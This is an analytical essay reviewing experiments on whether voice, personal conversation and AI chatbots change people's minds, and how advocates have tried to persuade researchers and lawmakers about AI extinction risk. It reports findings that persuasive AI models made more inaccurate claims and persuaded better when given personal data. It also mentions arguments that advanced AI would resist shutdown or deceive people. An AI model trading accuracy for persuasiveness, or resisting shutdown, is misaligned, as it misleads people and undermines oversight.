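Hearing an opponent's voice can make them seem more intelligent. In *The Humanizing Voice*, Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017) filmed six people with strong opinions on abortion, the war in Afghanistan, or country and rap music. About 300 other people watched one of the videos, listened to only the audio or read a transcript. They rated the speaker on qualities such as being rational and sophisticated, on a scale from −3 (much less than the average person) to 3 (much more).

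People who disagreed with the speaker gave an average of 0.06 after reading, 0.63 after listening and 0.82 after watching. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Most of the increase over reading therefore seems to come from hearing the voice, and a phone call might provide most of what a face-to-face meeting does in this respect.

The effect appeared again during the 2016 presidential primaries and on the weekend before the election, when the researchers also included statements that supporters had written themselves. In the last experiment, a computer voice read transcripts of the speeches. Listeners rated the speakers as less human overall than when they heard the real voices, which suggests that intonation and pace matter in addition to hearing a voice at all.

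The evidence on persuasion is weaker. In the primaries experiment, people who disagreed with a speaker scored 2.49 out of 6 on a persuasion index if they had heard the speaker and 2.10 if they had read the same case. But two of the index's four questions were about how hard the speaker had thought and how rational the speaker's beliefs were, which is close to what the main ratings measured. For the other two, people judged how persuasive the message was and how much it had changed their beliefs, and Chen and colleagues point out that such judgments rarely match how much a message changes attitudes. The listeners also heard recordings, so they could not reply.

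### Ten minutes on a doorstep

The best evidence that a personal conversation can change an attitude for months comes from deep canvassing. Canvassers knock on a voter's door, ask for the voter's opinion, listen without judging and exchange personal stories with the voter. An earlier, much-publicized study of doorstep persuasion was fake. Its data had suspicious patterns that the first author could not explain, and the co-author retracted the study, according to The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people?* (2016).

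David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two political scientists who had helped uncover the fraud, then ran their own trial. In South Florida, 56 canvassers told voters stories about transgender people and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. They reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) that a single conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months.

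Those conversations combined so many ingredients that nobody could tell which had worked, so Kalla and Broockman (2019) removed some of them in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. Across three experiments, 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters. In the first, about unauthorized immigrants, some canvassers used only arguments, while others also exchanged stories with voters without judging them. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. With the stories, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd.

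The voters who got only arguments spoke face to face with someone who asked for their views and could answer back, but their views still didn't change. This is awkward for anyone who expects a meeting to make an argument more convincing. Kalla and Broockman suggest that an explicit argument is easy to answer with another one. Someone who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they will still compete for jobs. Admitting a mistake also hurts people's self-image, and they can listen to a story without having to admit one.

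In the third experiment, canvassers shared stories with voters by phone and asked for theirs, this time about transgender people. The effect was 0.04 standard deviations, half as large as in the doorstep experiments. Physical presence may explain the difference, but Kalla and Broockman did not randomly assign voters from the same pool to a call or a visit, so it may have other causes. The calls did have some effect, so a visit was not essential.

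Later work casts doubt on the idea that good listening makes people easier to persuade. *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Porat, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,485 people each had a video conversation of about ten minutes with a canvasser. The experiment varied separately whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened well. The story changed attitudes, and the change lasted at least five weeks. Good listening gave people a better opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder about what they heard, but it didn't make the story more persuasive.

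So people can come to like and respect a speaker without moving toward the speaker's view. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, compared the kinds of story used in such conversations. They found support for letting people hear about someone else's experience, which is also a kind of information.

Personal contact has less effect when people have already heard the arguments. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate is zero. By a general election, most voters know the candidates and picked a party long ago.

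### Exchange without a person

AI chatbots let researchers study conversation without physical presence. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a position chosen in advance. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. For comparison, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the same AI.

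Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model (a difference of 2.9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement) and 52% more persuasive with another (3.6 points). These figures imply that the message alone moved people about seven points and the conversation a little over ten. So less than a page of text had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation lasting several minutes. The remaining third may not all be due to the exchange itself, since the conversation also took longer and had room for more material.

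How far the AI moved people depended heavily on what it said. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models different instructions, and the most effective was to provide facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as it could. An instruction modeled on deep canvassing did worse than that. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points.

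This looks like the reverse of the doorstep result, where arguments failed and stories worked, but the two may be compatible. The canvassers were trying to change feelings about a group of people, while most of the issues the chatbots discussed were policy questions. A chatbot also has no personal experiences to recount, and few canvassers could produce 25 relevant facts in ten minutes, as one of the models did on average when told to use information.

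Conversation with an AI can weaken even beliefs thought to resist evidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people about a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported claim they believed, then had an AI argue against it over two rounds. Confidence fell by 10 points out of 100 for the conspiracy theories, or about 12% of its starting level, and by 5 points for the other claims.

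The researchers told some participants that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with an expert, and found no detectable difference in how persuasive the conversations were. In the second group, 45% wrote afterward as if the expert had been human and 21% suspected an AI. The result held when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI, and they concluded that the facts were what persuaded people. However, everyone in the experiment had a debunking conversation, so it is stronger evidence of how the versions compare than of how effective any of them was.

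Chen and colleagues came closer to comparing conversation with seeing and hearing a person. In an experiment with 5,198 people, some chatted with an AI that argued for letting unauthorized immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described undocumented students who had excelled at school but could not afford college. On a five-point scale, the chat moved support by 0.363 points and the video by 0.349, which is effectively the same. The AI was equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or a human.

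The teacher couldn't answer questions and the chatbot had no face, but each apparently made up for what it lacked. These experiments can't rule out a further effect of physical presence, because believing that a human typed a message is very different from sitting across a table from someone.

### Why another experiment found no gain from exchange

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues. It reports two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on what schools teach. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view in one of four ways: a single general message, a single message tailored to the participant, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn interview that encouraged participants to find their own reasons to change. Most versions moved participants' views by between 2.5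 and 4 points out of 100. Neither tailoring nor back-and-forth conversation was clearly more persuasive than the general message, and the interview was often the least persuasive.

Part of the explanation is that if exchange adds 41% to 52% to an effect of 2.5 to 4 points, the gain is only about one or two points. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a benefit proportionally as large as the one in the British study.

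The experiments also tested different things. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the mental effort of taking part in a conversation, and it helped that the core arguments were much the same in every version. Their conversations took a few minutes at most, and in the interview the AI offered no new information. Hackenburg and colleagues let their models bring in whatever might help, and found that the models did best when they brought in more. Conversation probably helps when it gives the listener something relevant they didn't have, and adds little when it repeats the same points over more turns.

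The evidence on fitting arguments to the person is also mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for holding it, and in some cases personal details such as age and party. Across all methods this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger benefit. Its 900 participants argued an assigned side of a question in ten-minute typed debates against either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 knew a participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics, the odds that the participant moved toward their opponent's view were 81% higher than after a debate with a human who knew none of this. Human debaters were no more persuasive when they had the same details.

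The British experiments deserve more weight on this point because they were far larger and the 81% estimate is uncertain, with a range of 26% to 161%. Tailoring an argument in advance may also add little in a live conversation, because once a listener has stated an objection, knowing it is more useful to the speaker than knowing the listener's age.

Salvi and colleagues also found that participants in formal debates tended to move toward the side they had been assigned to defend, except when they debated GPT-4 and it had personal details about them. A staged debate about AI risk might harden the debaters' views in the same way, even if it informs the audience.

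### How long the effects last

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, tried to reproduce deep canvassing with a chatbot. The chatbot discussed transgender rights in terms of each participant's own moral values over about six exchanges. Support immediately rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question, but much of the gain had disappeared a week later. Other experiments found more durable changes.

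| What people experienced | Time of follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Doorstep conversation with stories (Kalla and Broockman) | Four months | A detectable effect |
| Video call with a story (*Listen for a change?*) | Five weeks | A clear effect |
| Recorded video of a teacher (Chen and colleagues) | Five weeks | 56% of the first effect |
| Typed conversation with an AI (Chen and colleagues) | Five weeks | 57% |
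| Typed conversation with an AI (Hackenburg and colleagues) | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Typed conversation with an AI (Crabtree and colleagues) | One week | Much less than at first |

The doorstep effects lasted a long time, perhaps partly because of physical presence, but topic and content probably matter too. The effects of Chen and colleagues' chatbot and video faded at the same rate, and the three chatbot experiments differ widely from one another. The doorstep effect was also small to begin with.

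Whatever the cause, a survey taken right after a conversation overstates the conversation's lasting effect. If about half of the change remains after a month, people surveyed as they leave a meeting on AI risk will report roughly twice the effect that remains a month later.

### What being in the room probably adds

None of these experiments had people make the same case in person and in text and then measured what the audience believed, so they don't show whether arguing in person is more persuasive. The indirect evidence suggests that much of the benefit of a meeting comes from relevant information and the chance to discuss it, because people also change their minds in typed conversations with a machine.

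Physical presence seems more useful for getting the conversation to happen. The participants in the chatbot experiments had signed up for paid surveys, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would choose to keep up such demanding discussions in ordinary life. A busy researcher can leave a long essay on AI risk unread for years, but will probably listen to a colleague who has come to talk about it.

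A meeting may also change what opponents think of each other. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, people moved toward the other side's position on immigration but were no more willing to see its supporters as reasonable. In Schroeder and colleagues' work, hearing opponents' voices clearly increased respect for them, with only tentative signs of persuasion. Respect might matter more over years than over ten minutes, since people who think their opponents are reasonable have a reason to keep talking to them. None of the experiments lasted long enough to test this.

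### Why experts may respond differently

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public with little reason to know the best arguments on a given policy, so the relevant facts an AI gave them were often new to them. The skeptics and concerned participants of 2023, however, could already summarize each other's cases. A person who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to update on hearing it again, however well it is delivered.

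Experts also have counterarguments ready. If a canvasser's explicit argument leads an ordinary voter to think of a reply, an argument about AI risk should lead someone who has debated the subject for a decade to think of several. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, even GPT-4 given personal details about its opponents had no statistically clear advantage on the topics where people's opinions were strongest, though the estimate was still positive.

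An AI can refute a false claim about a past event with documents and measurements, but no such records exist yet for predictions about 2100. Conspiracy theories are therefore a weaker comparison than they might seem, even though believers are often well informed in their own way. Stories are a poor substitute for the missing evidence because no one has lived through an AI catastrophe.

A conversation about AI risk that worked as well as the ones about conspiracy theories would still leave skeptics and concerned experts far apart. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell from about 85 to 75 on the 100-point scale. If those scores are treated as probabilities, the odds fell by a factor of just under two. An update of the same size would move a concerned expert from 25% to about 15%, or a skeptic from 0.1% to just under 0.2%.

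Experts can gain something from discussion that the public may not. When two people know the same arguments, their disagreement often depends on an intuition that neither has written down, and questions can bring it out. Holden Karnofsky's typed exchange with Nate Soares brought out such an intuition, though they still disagreed afterward.

### Being persuaded and being right

Conversation and physical presence can help bad arguments as well as good ones. Schroeder and colleagues recorded speakers from both sides of each dispute, and on average opponents thought better of a speaker they could hear. Because both sides gain this advantage, it can't help a listener tell which side is right, and neither can the discomfort of refusing someone face to face.

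An argument full of factual claims can also mislead. In one experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a version of GPT-4o to use information made it more persuasive but lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. But participants had little chance to check about two dozen claims while they were chatting. An expert would catch more of the errors, but a fast speaker can make claims more quickly than even an expert can check them.

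For the same reason, it isn't obviously bad when the effect of a conversation fades, since people may be forgetting a sound argument or shaking off the influence of a charming speaker. Someone who changes their credence after a meeting can write down the reasons a few days later and see whether they still hold up, though a sound judgment may fail this test if it is hard to put into words.

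## Attempts to change minds about AI risk in person

Nate Soares has mostly stopped trying to persuade established researchers who disagree with him, but he still speaks to the public. On 11 March 2026 he gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the organizers polled the audience before and after. Other people have interviewed AI researchers one at a time, briefed politicians or held public debates about AI risk. They have measured the results in very different ways, and often poorly.

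### A lecture at Harvard

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then talked with him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting what people want.

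The anonymous poll adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment, adding the assumption that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints. About 180 people attended, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 who could be matched across both polls. About half of them worked outside academia, and 9% were faculty or academic researchers.

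Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change: people chose ranges rather than exact figures, so the median could only move from one range's midpoint to another. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
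| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject before. Estimates before the event were similar at every level of familiarity, so the experts had as much room to raise theirs as the newcomers did. The pattern most likely arose because people who knew the arguments had already taken them into account. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have been better able to appreciate the objections, but only two of the ten experts changed their estimates at all.

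Poll respondents reported their familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several new arguments might have concluded they had known very little beforehand, which would make the difference between newcomers and experts look larger than it was.

People also became more confident in their estimates, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain the most confidence. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had really changed their views. But a stirring talk could raise both estimates and confidence without giving anyone a good reason, and confidence also rose among people whose estimates stayed the same.

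The study had no control group, so nobody knows how far the estimates would have moved if the same people had watched a recording or read the book. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Forty people answered only the first poll, and some may have left early because they were unimpressed. Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to give higher numbers, although the poll was anonymous.

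They did not poll the audience again. If the effect faded as quickly as in the chatbot experiments that followed people for a month or more, the six-point rise would have shrunk to between two and four points.

### Interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates talked one-on-one with 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five through informal recommendations. The researchers had agreed to an interview, but unlike the Harvard audience, most had not sought out an event about AI risk.

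Gates asked the researchers what they thought of two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them. The researchers were split on whether each argument was valid. Many of those who objected expected ordinary development, testing and human oversight to deal with the problem. Some pointed out that people's goals also conflict, and thought this limited how bad misaligned AI could be.

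Gates asked 58 of the 97 researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 had, the share would be 25%.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or about a dozen people, said it had led them to do something new at work. None of that dozen had expressed an interest in alignment research during the interview, though 13 others had, so what people say at the end of a conversation may be a poor guide to what they do next.

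The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether the person had reported a change of mind during the interview, with a correlation of 0.49. Neither their opinion of the two arguments nor their forecast of when AGI would arrive helped to predict it. People new to the subject may have been more likely to report a lasting effect, as at Harvard, but Gates found it hard to tell. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments in the first place. The analysis covered many such relationships without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

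Some people seem to have changed their minds during the conversation. Thirty said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it might. Gates's colleague checked four of these nine cases and found that the estimate came later.

These results sound far better than those of Soares's hundred hours with Paul Christiano, but Gates set an easier standard. A "lasting effect" could be large or small, and could even mean that someone had become surer the arguments were wrong. The researchers were answering the person who had interviewed them, so they may have wanted to be polite. Gates had no comparison group who read the same arguments, and AI kept advancing during the months before the follow-up.

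Gates thinks the long one-on-one format probably helped. The published summaries don't specify whether the interviews took place in person or by video, so the interviews are better evidence about conversation than about physical presence. Who makes the argument probably matters too. According to Field, Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material written for them, usually by other machine-learning researchers, to more philosophical material.

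### Briefings for politicians

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has held short meetings on a much larger scale. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) describes 140 introductory briefings in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026. Politicians attended 126 of them, and only their staff attended the other 14. García Martínez, who leads this work, began with no contacts in Parliament.

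*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026, 93 of them in the UK Parliament and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI went on to sign. The assessment relies partly on ControlAI's own figures, and its two authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they disclose. Some meetings were online and others in person, and the assessment does not give separate success rates for the two.

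ControlAI has since taken the same approach to other countries. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) reports that the group had briefed a total of 279 lawmakers by March 2026, along with more than 90 US congressional offices. In Canada, one staff member had briefed over 135 lawmakers for at least half an hour each by late November 2026, and over 40 publicly supported the Canadian statement (Ishual, 2026, *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*).

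García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that politicians understand the issue and care about it. Signing the UK statement shows that politicians were willing to support it publicly, but it didn't require them to estimate the risk of extinction. The statement begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing that risk a global priority, which a skeptic could accept as a fact about what they said. It then says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A politician worried about cyberattacks or an arms race could agree while thinking extinction very unlikely.

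ControlAI also published no before-and-after measure of the politicians' beliefs. Some may already have been worried and needed only an invitation to say so. Those who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the subject than those who didn't, so the 48.5% can't be applied to politicians in general.

The first signatures are probably the best evidence of belief. Several politicians and their staff saw ControlAI's draft and predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", so the earliest supporters seemed to be taking a real political risk. Once 40 to 50 people had signed, García Martínez found it easier to recruit others. Supporters introduced their colleagues, and politicians felt more comfortable joining once people they trusted were involved. More constituents were also writing to politicians about AI. Some later supporters may have looked into the issue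 because a colleague took it seriously, while others may have felt safer in a larger group.

In September 2026 more than 70 members of the UK Parliament went further and asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on building superintelligence. They included 15 former ministers, and the government rejected the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Supporting a ban is a clearer sign of concern than supporting regulation. But a politician risks less by endorsing a bill that is unlikely to pass, and bills of this kind very rarely become law, as Out-Law News notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

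### The Munk debate

At Harvard, one speaker made the case for concern and a moderator raised objections. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, gave both sides equal time on 22 June 2023. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. After opening statements and rebuttals, the four talked freely for about 40 minutes.

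Before the Munk Debate on artificial intelligence, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. According to von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, the voting system apparently failed during the second vote, so the organizers asked people to vote later by email. The first published result was 61% to 39%, and the final one was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

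The number of people who voted by email is unclear, and they may not have been typical of the audience. Even if everyone had voted, support could have shifted this much without anyone being persuaded. If about 18% of the audience had become unsure and voted at random the second time, support would have fallen from 67% to 64%, because random votes split roughly evenly and so help the smaller side. Robin Hanson has noticed that the side with less support at the start of a debate almost always gains, and he guesses that equal speaking time makes the two positions seem more equally plausible.

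The swing doesn't show how many people changed their minds either. Munk Debates (2023) reported in a news item that only 3% of the audience had. But a three-point drop in support could mean that three people in a hundred turned against the motion, or that 20 turned against it and 17 in favor. To tell these apart, the organizers would have needed to match each person's two votes, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard.

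The motion was also ambiguous. LeCun thought AI was not an existential threat because people would keep it under control. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognize the threat so that they would do the work needed to control it. A listener who expected that work to succeed could have voted either way.

Von Wendt, who firmly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, thought their arguments were much stronger but that LeCun and Mitchell came across as quite convincing. He suspected that the audience found familiar points, such as that people have always feared new technology, easier to grasp than unfamiliar arguments about AI goals. One of his readers thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but moved toward Bengio, mostly because the reader already knew and agreed with everything LeCun and Mitchell had said. So a person can think one side won a debate and still have good reason to move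 toward the other.

### How Holden Karnofsky changed his mind

Much longer contact may have helped change Holden Karnofsky's mind. In 2012 he publicly criticized Soares's institute, MIRI, which was then called the Singularity Institute. Four years later he made AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy. His case is useful because he started as a critic, later explained why he changed his mind, and acted on his new view.

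One of Karnofsky's earlier objections was that people might build AI as a tool without goals of its own. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explains that he at first guessed experts had strong reasons not to worry and weren't bothering to answer people who did. He thought the difference between tools and agents might be one of those reasons.

He attributes his change of view to getting to know the AI and machine-learning communities better, seeing how people received Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and hearing reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He also mentions updates "on a variety of other fronts", but in this explanation he doesn't single out time with any one person.

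This kind of contact can give people good reason to update even if nobody offers a new argument. Someone might put the risk at 10% based on the published arguments alone, but think there is an 80% chance that experts have an unpublished rebuttal that would lower it to 0.1%. Their overall estimate would then be about 2%. If they get to know the experts and become convinced that no such rebuttal exists, their estimate should rise to 10%. They would be unlikely to learn this from journals, since experts seldom publish their reasons for ignoring a subject.

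*Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes three related changes in Karnofsky's views during the same years. He changed his mind about AI risk, about how promising many of the people and ideas in effective altruism were, and about how much weight to give to metrics and "feedback loops" when judging an idea. The last change could have affected his view of AI directly, because someone who insists less on measurable results can take theoretical arguments about a danger that nobody has yet observed more seriously.

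These changes fit the earlier account of beliefs that support one another, but they would also fit a person gradually adopting the outlook of new friends. Karnofsky's account is consistent with both, and people are not always good judges of what changed their own minds. AI was also advancing quickly. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

Whatever the cause, Karnofsky acted on his change of mind. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that the organization would place a bigger "bet" on AI risk that year than on its other focus areas, though it would not necessarily spend more money on it. That is much stronger evidence of a change of belief than a poll answer after a lecture.

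### Whether contact conveys reasons or produces conformity

People who spend months with a group often come to share its opinions. They may have heard good arguments, or they may want to fit in. Copying a friend's opinion can be reasonable, since the view of a sensible, well-informed friend is evidence. But it is a mistake for others to count the copied opinion as a separate judgment. Suppose one politician's support for a statement doubles an observer's odds that the danger is real. Support from ten politicians who judged independently would multiply the odds by about 1,000, but if nine of them copied the first, it should only double the odds.

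Asking people privately is one way to tell whether they were persuaded by reasons or are conforming. A person who is only going along with a group should be less worried in an anonymous survey than in public, and their worry should fade after they leave the group. The Harvard poll was anonymous, but people answered it while still sitting in the audience. ControlAI's signatures are public by design. An anonymous survey of the signatories a year later would give a better idea of what they believe.

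Another test is to ask people what changed their minds and see how they react if that reason turns out to be wrong. García Martínez reports that politicians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI to deceive people or resist shutdown. A politician who became worried for that reason should worry less if researchers find a reliable way to prevent such behavior. If the politician stays just as worried and finds a new reason, the original one may not have mattered much. But the test might be unfair to experts who rely on intuition.

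If people are exchanging reasons, the hosts should sometimes change their minds too. Kestin and Soares recorded how much the audience's views changed, but not whether the objections changed Soares's views. ControlAI counts the politicians who join its campaign, but doesn't report whether any of them changed its staff's estimates of the risk.

A stronger test would vary the order in which people meet the two sides. Researchers could recruit undecided AI experts and have each spend a month with a safety group and a month with a group of skeptics, in an order decided by coin toss. Experts who responded only to reasons should end up with about the same average estimate in either order, because the order of the evidence shouldn't change the conclusion. If they conformed, they would probably end up closer to the views of the group they had visited last. Forgetting could have a similar effect, so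 the researchers would need to check what the experts remembered from the first month.

The difference matters because advocates of every view can arrange meetings. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Lgonza and their co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between UK ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. If contact mostly produces conformity, ministers' opinions will depend largely on who gets to see them. If it mostly conveys reasons, hearing from one side much more often is still a problem, but a few good meetings with the other side could do a lot to correct it.

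None of these efforts randomly assigned experts to hear the same case in person or remotely, so they can't show how much physical presence adds. Harvard's event would be easy to turn into such a test because the organizers put a recording online. Researchers could invite AI experts to a similar talk, send a random half the recording instead, and ask everyone for an estimate before the talk, right afterward and several months later.

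| Effort | Audience | Measured change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard talk, 2026 | 89 people from a self-selected public audience | Mean risk estimate rose 6 points | No control group or later follow-up |
| Gates's interviews, 2022 | 97 AI researchers | 51% of those who replied months later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs | Size and direction of the effect unknown |
| ControlAI's UK briefings, 2024–2026 | Politicians who agreed to meet | About 48.5% of those not already supporting the campaign signed its statement | A signature doesn't show what someone believes |
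| ControlAI's Canadian briefings, 2025–2026 | Over 135 lawmakers | Over 40 lawmakers publicly support the statement | No measure of their earlier views |
| Munk debate, 2023 | Public audience | Agreement that AI is an existential threat fell 3 points | Second vote by email, with an unknown number of replies |
| Karnofsky's contact with AI researchers, 2012–2016 | One funder | Went from critic of MIRI to making AI risk a priority | One person's account, with several possible causes |

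## Why persuading people one at a time may not change what happens

Thousands of people build AI systems, but only a few decide which systems get built. An advocate who could reliably change minds would still need time to reach them, and their new beliefs would still have to change their decisions.

### The hours it would take

The 2023 collaboration is the closest test so far of whether long, careful argument brings skeptics and concerned experts closer to agreement. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on it. If each of the 2,778 researchers who answered that year's AI Impacts survey spent as long, the total would be about 86,000 hours, or 43 working years of 2,000 hours each. The table shows the same calculation for other formats.

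| Format | Hours per person | Working years for 2,778 people |
|---|---|---|
| Gates's interviews | About 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2023 collaboration, concerned participants | 31 | 43 |
| 2023 collaboration, skeptics | 80 | 111 |
| Soares's attempts to agree with Christiano | About 100 | 139 |

These figures don't include the persuader's time. They also leave out most of the field, since the great majority of researchers who received the survey didn't answer it.

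The whole exercise would take 43 years of work, which an organization with 43 employees does in one year. A wealthy funder could pay for that, but the resulting change would be small and uncertain. In 2023 those hours brought the two groups only slightly closer, and policy news probably accounts for part of that.

Short interviews seem to achieve much more for the time they take. About 15% of the researchers who answered Gates's follow-up said the interview had led them to do something new at work. Interviewing 2,778 people would take little more than one working year, and if the same share responded this way, more than 400 would do something new. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have done so anyway. Still, time seems to be a serious obstacle to arguing out deep disagreements across a whole field, but a minor one to raising the subject with people who haven't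 thought about it.

### The people who are easiest to persuade

Soares's talk at Harvard mostly shifted the views of people who were new to the subject. The organizers of a campaign of such talks could therefore report many successes without changing the views of their most determined opponents.

A persuasion campaign would also have to keep going. Suppose it persuades 200 researchers a year in a field of 20,000, and a tenth of all researchers leave the field each year. The persuaded researchers leave at the same rate, so their number levels off at 2,000, when 200 of them leave each year. If some also return to their old views, so that the campaign loses half of its converts each year in total, their number levels off at 400. If the field is growing, either number becomes a smaller share of it over time.

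Turnover among researchers can also help. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. New researchers have no published opinions to defend, and one university course can reach every new class. But a new generation takes decades to replace the old one, and Christiano fears an AI takeover within three years. People who expect slower progress can wait longer for a new generation, but they also have less reason to run the campaign.

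### People who change their minds and leave

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He decided to tell no one, but when war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project, but the others finished the bomb without him.

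AI companies can also replace researchers who leave. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Google went on developing AI. When a researcher resigns, the company loses only the difference between that person and the next-best candidate. That difference may be large for a few people, but it is probably small for most.

Resignations can even make the remaining staff less worried on average. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers are worried about AI risk and 15 of them resign. If three of their 15 replacements are worried, the number of worried researchers falls from 30 to 18. But a resignation can attract public attention, as Hinton's did, and someone who moves into safety research adds to a much smaller group. Persuading a person to start useful work may therefore achieve more than persuading them to stop harmful work.

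Some people accept that AI may be extremely dangerous and build it anyway. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement about extinction, and their companies have since built much more powerful systems. A developer who expects rivals to go ahead regardless may sincerely think the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. A higher estimate of the risk could even give that developer a reason to hurry. The questions that Bristow and colleagues list as dividing people who work on AI include how far anyone can steer a technology and how far competition has already determined the outcome. An advocate may therefore convince a developer that AI is dangerous without convincing them that holding back would help.

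Research on persuasion also finds gaps between what people think and what they do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite earlier work in which the effects of AI conversations on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behavior. In their own experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence. When the same people received another pound about four and a half months later, the researchers no longer detected an effect.

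### When one developer is enough

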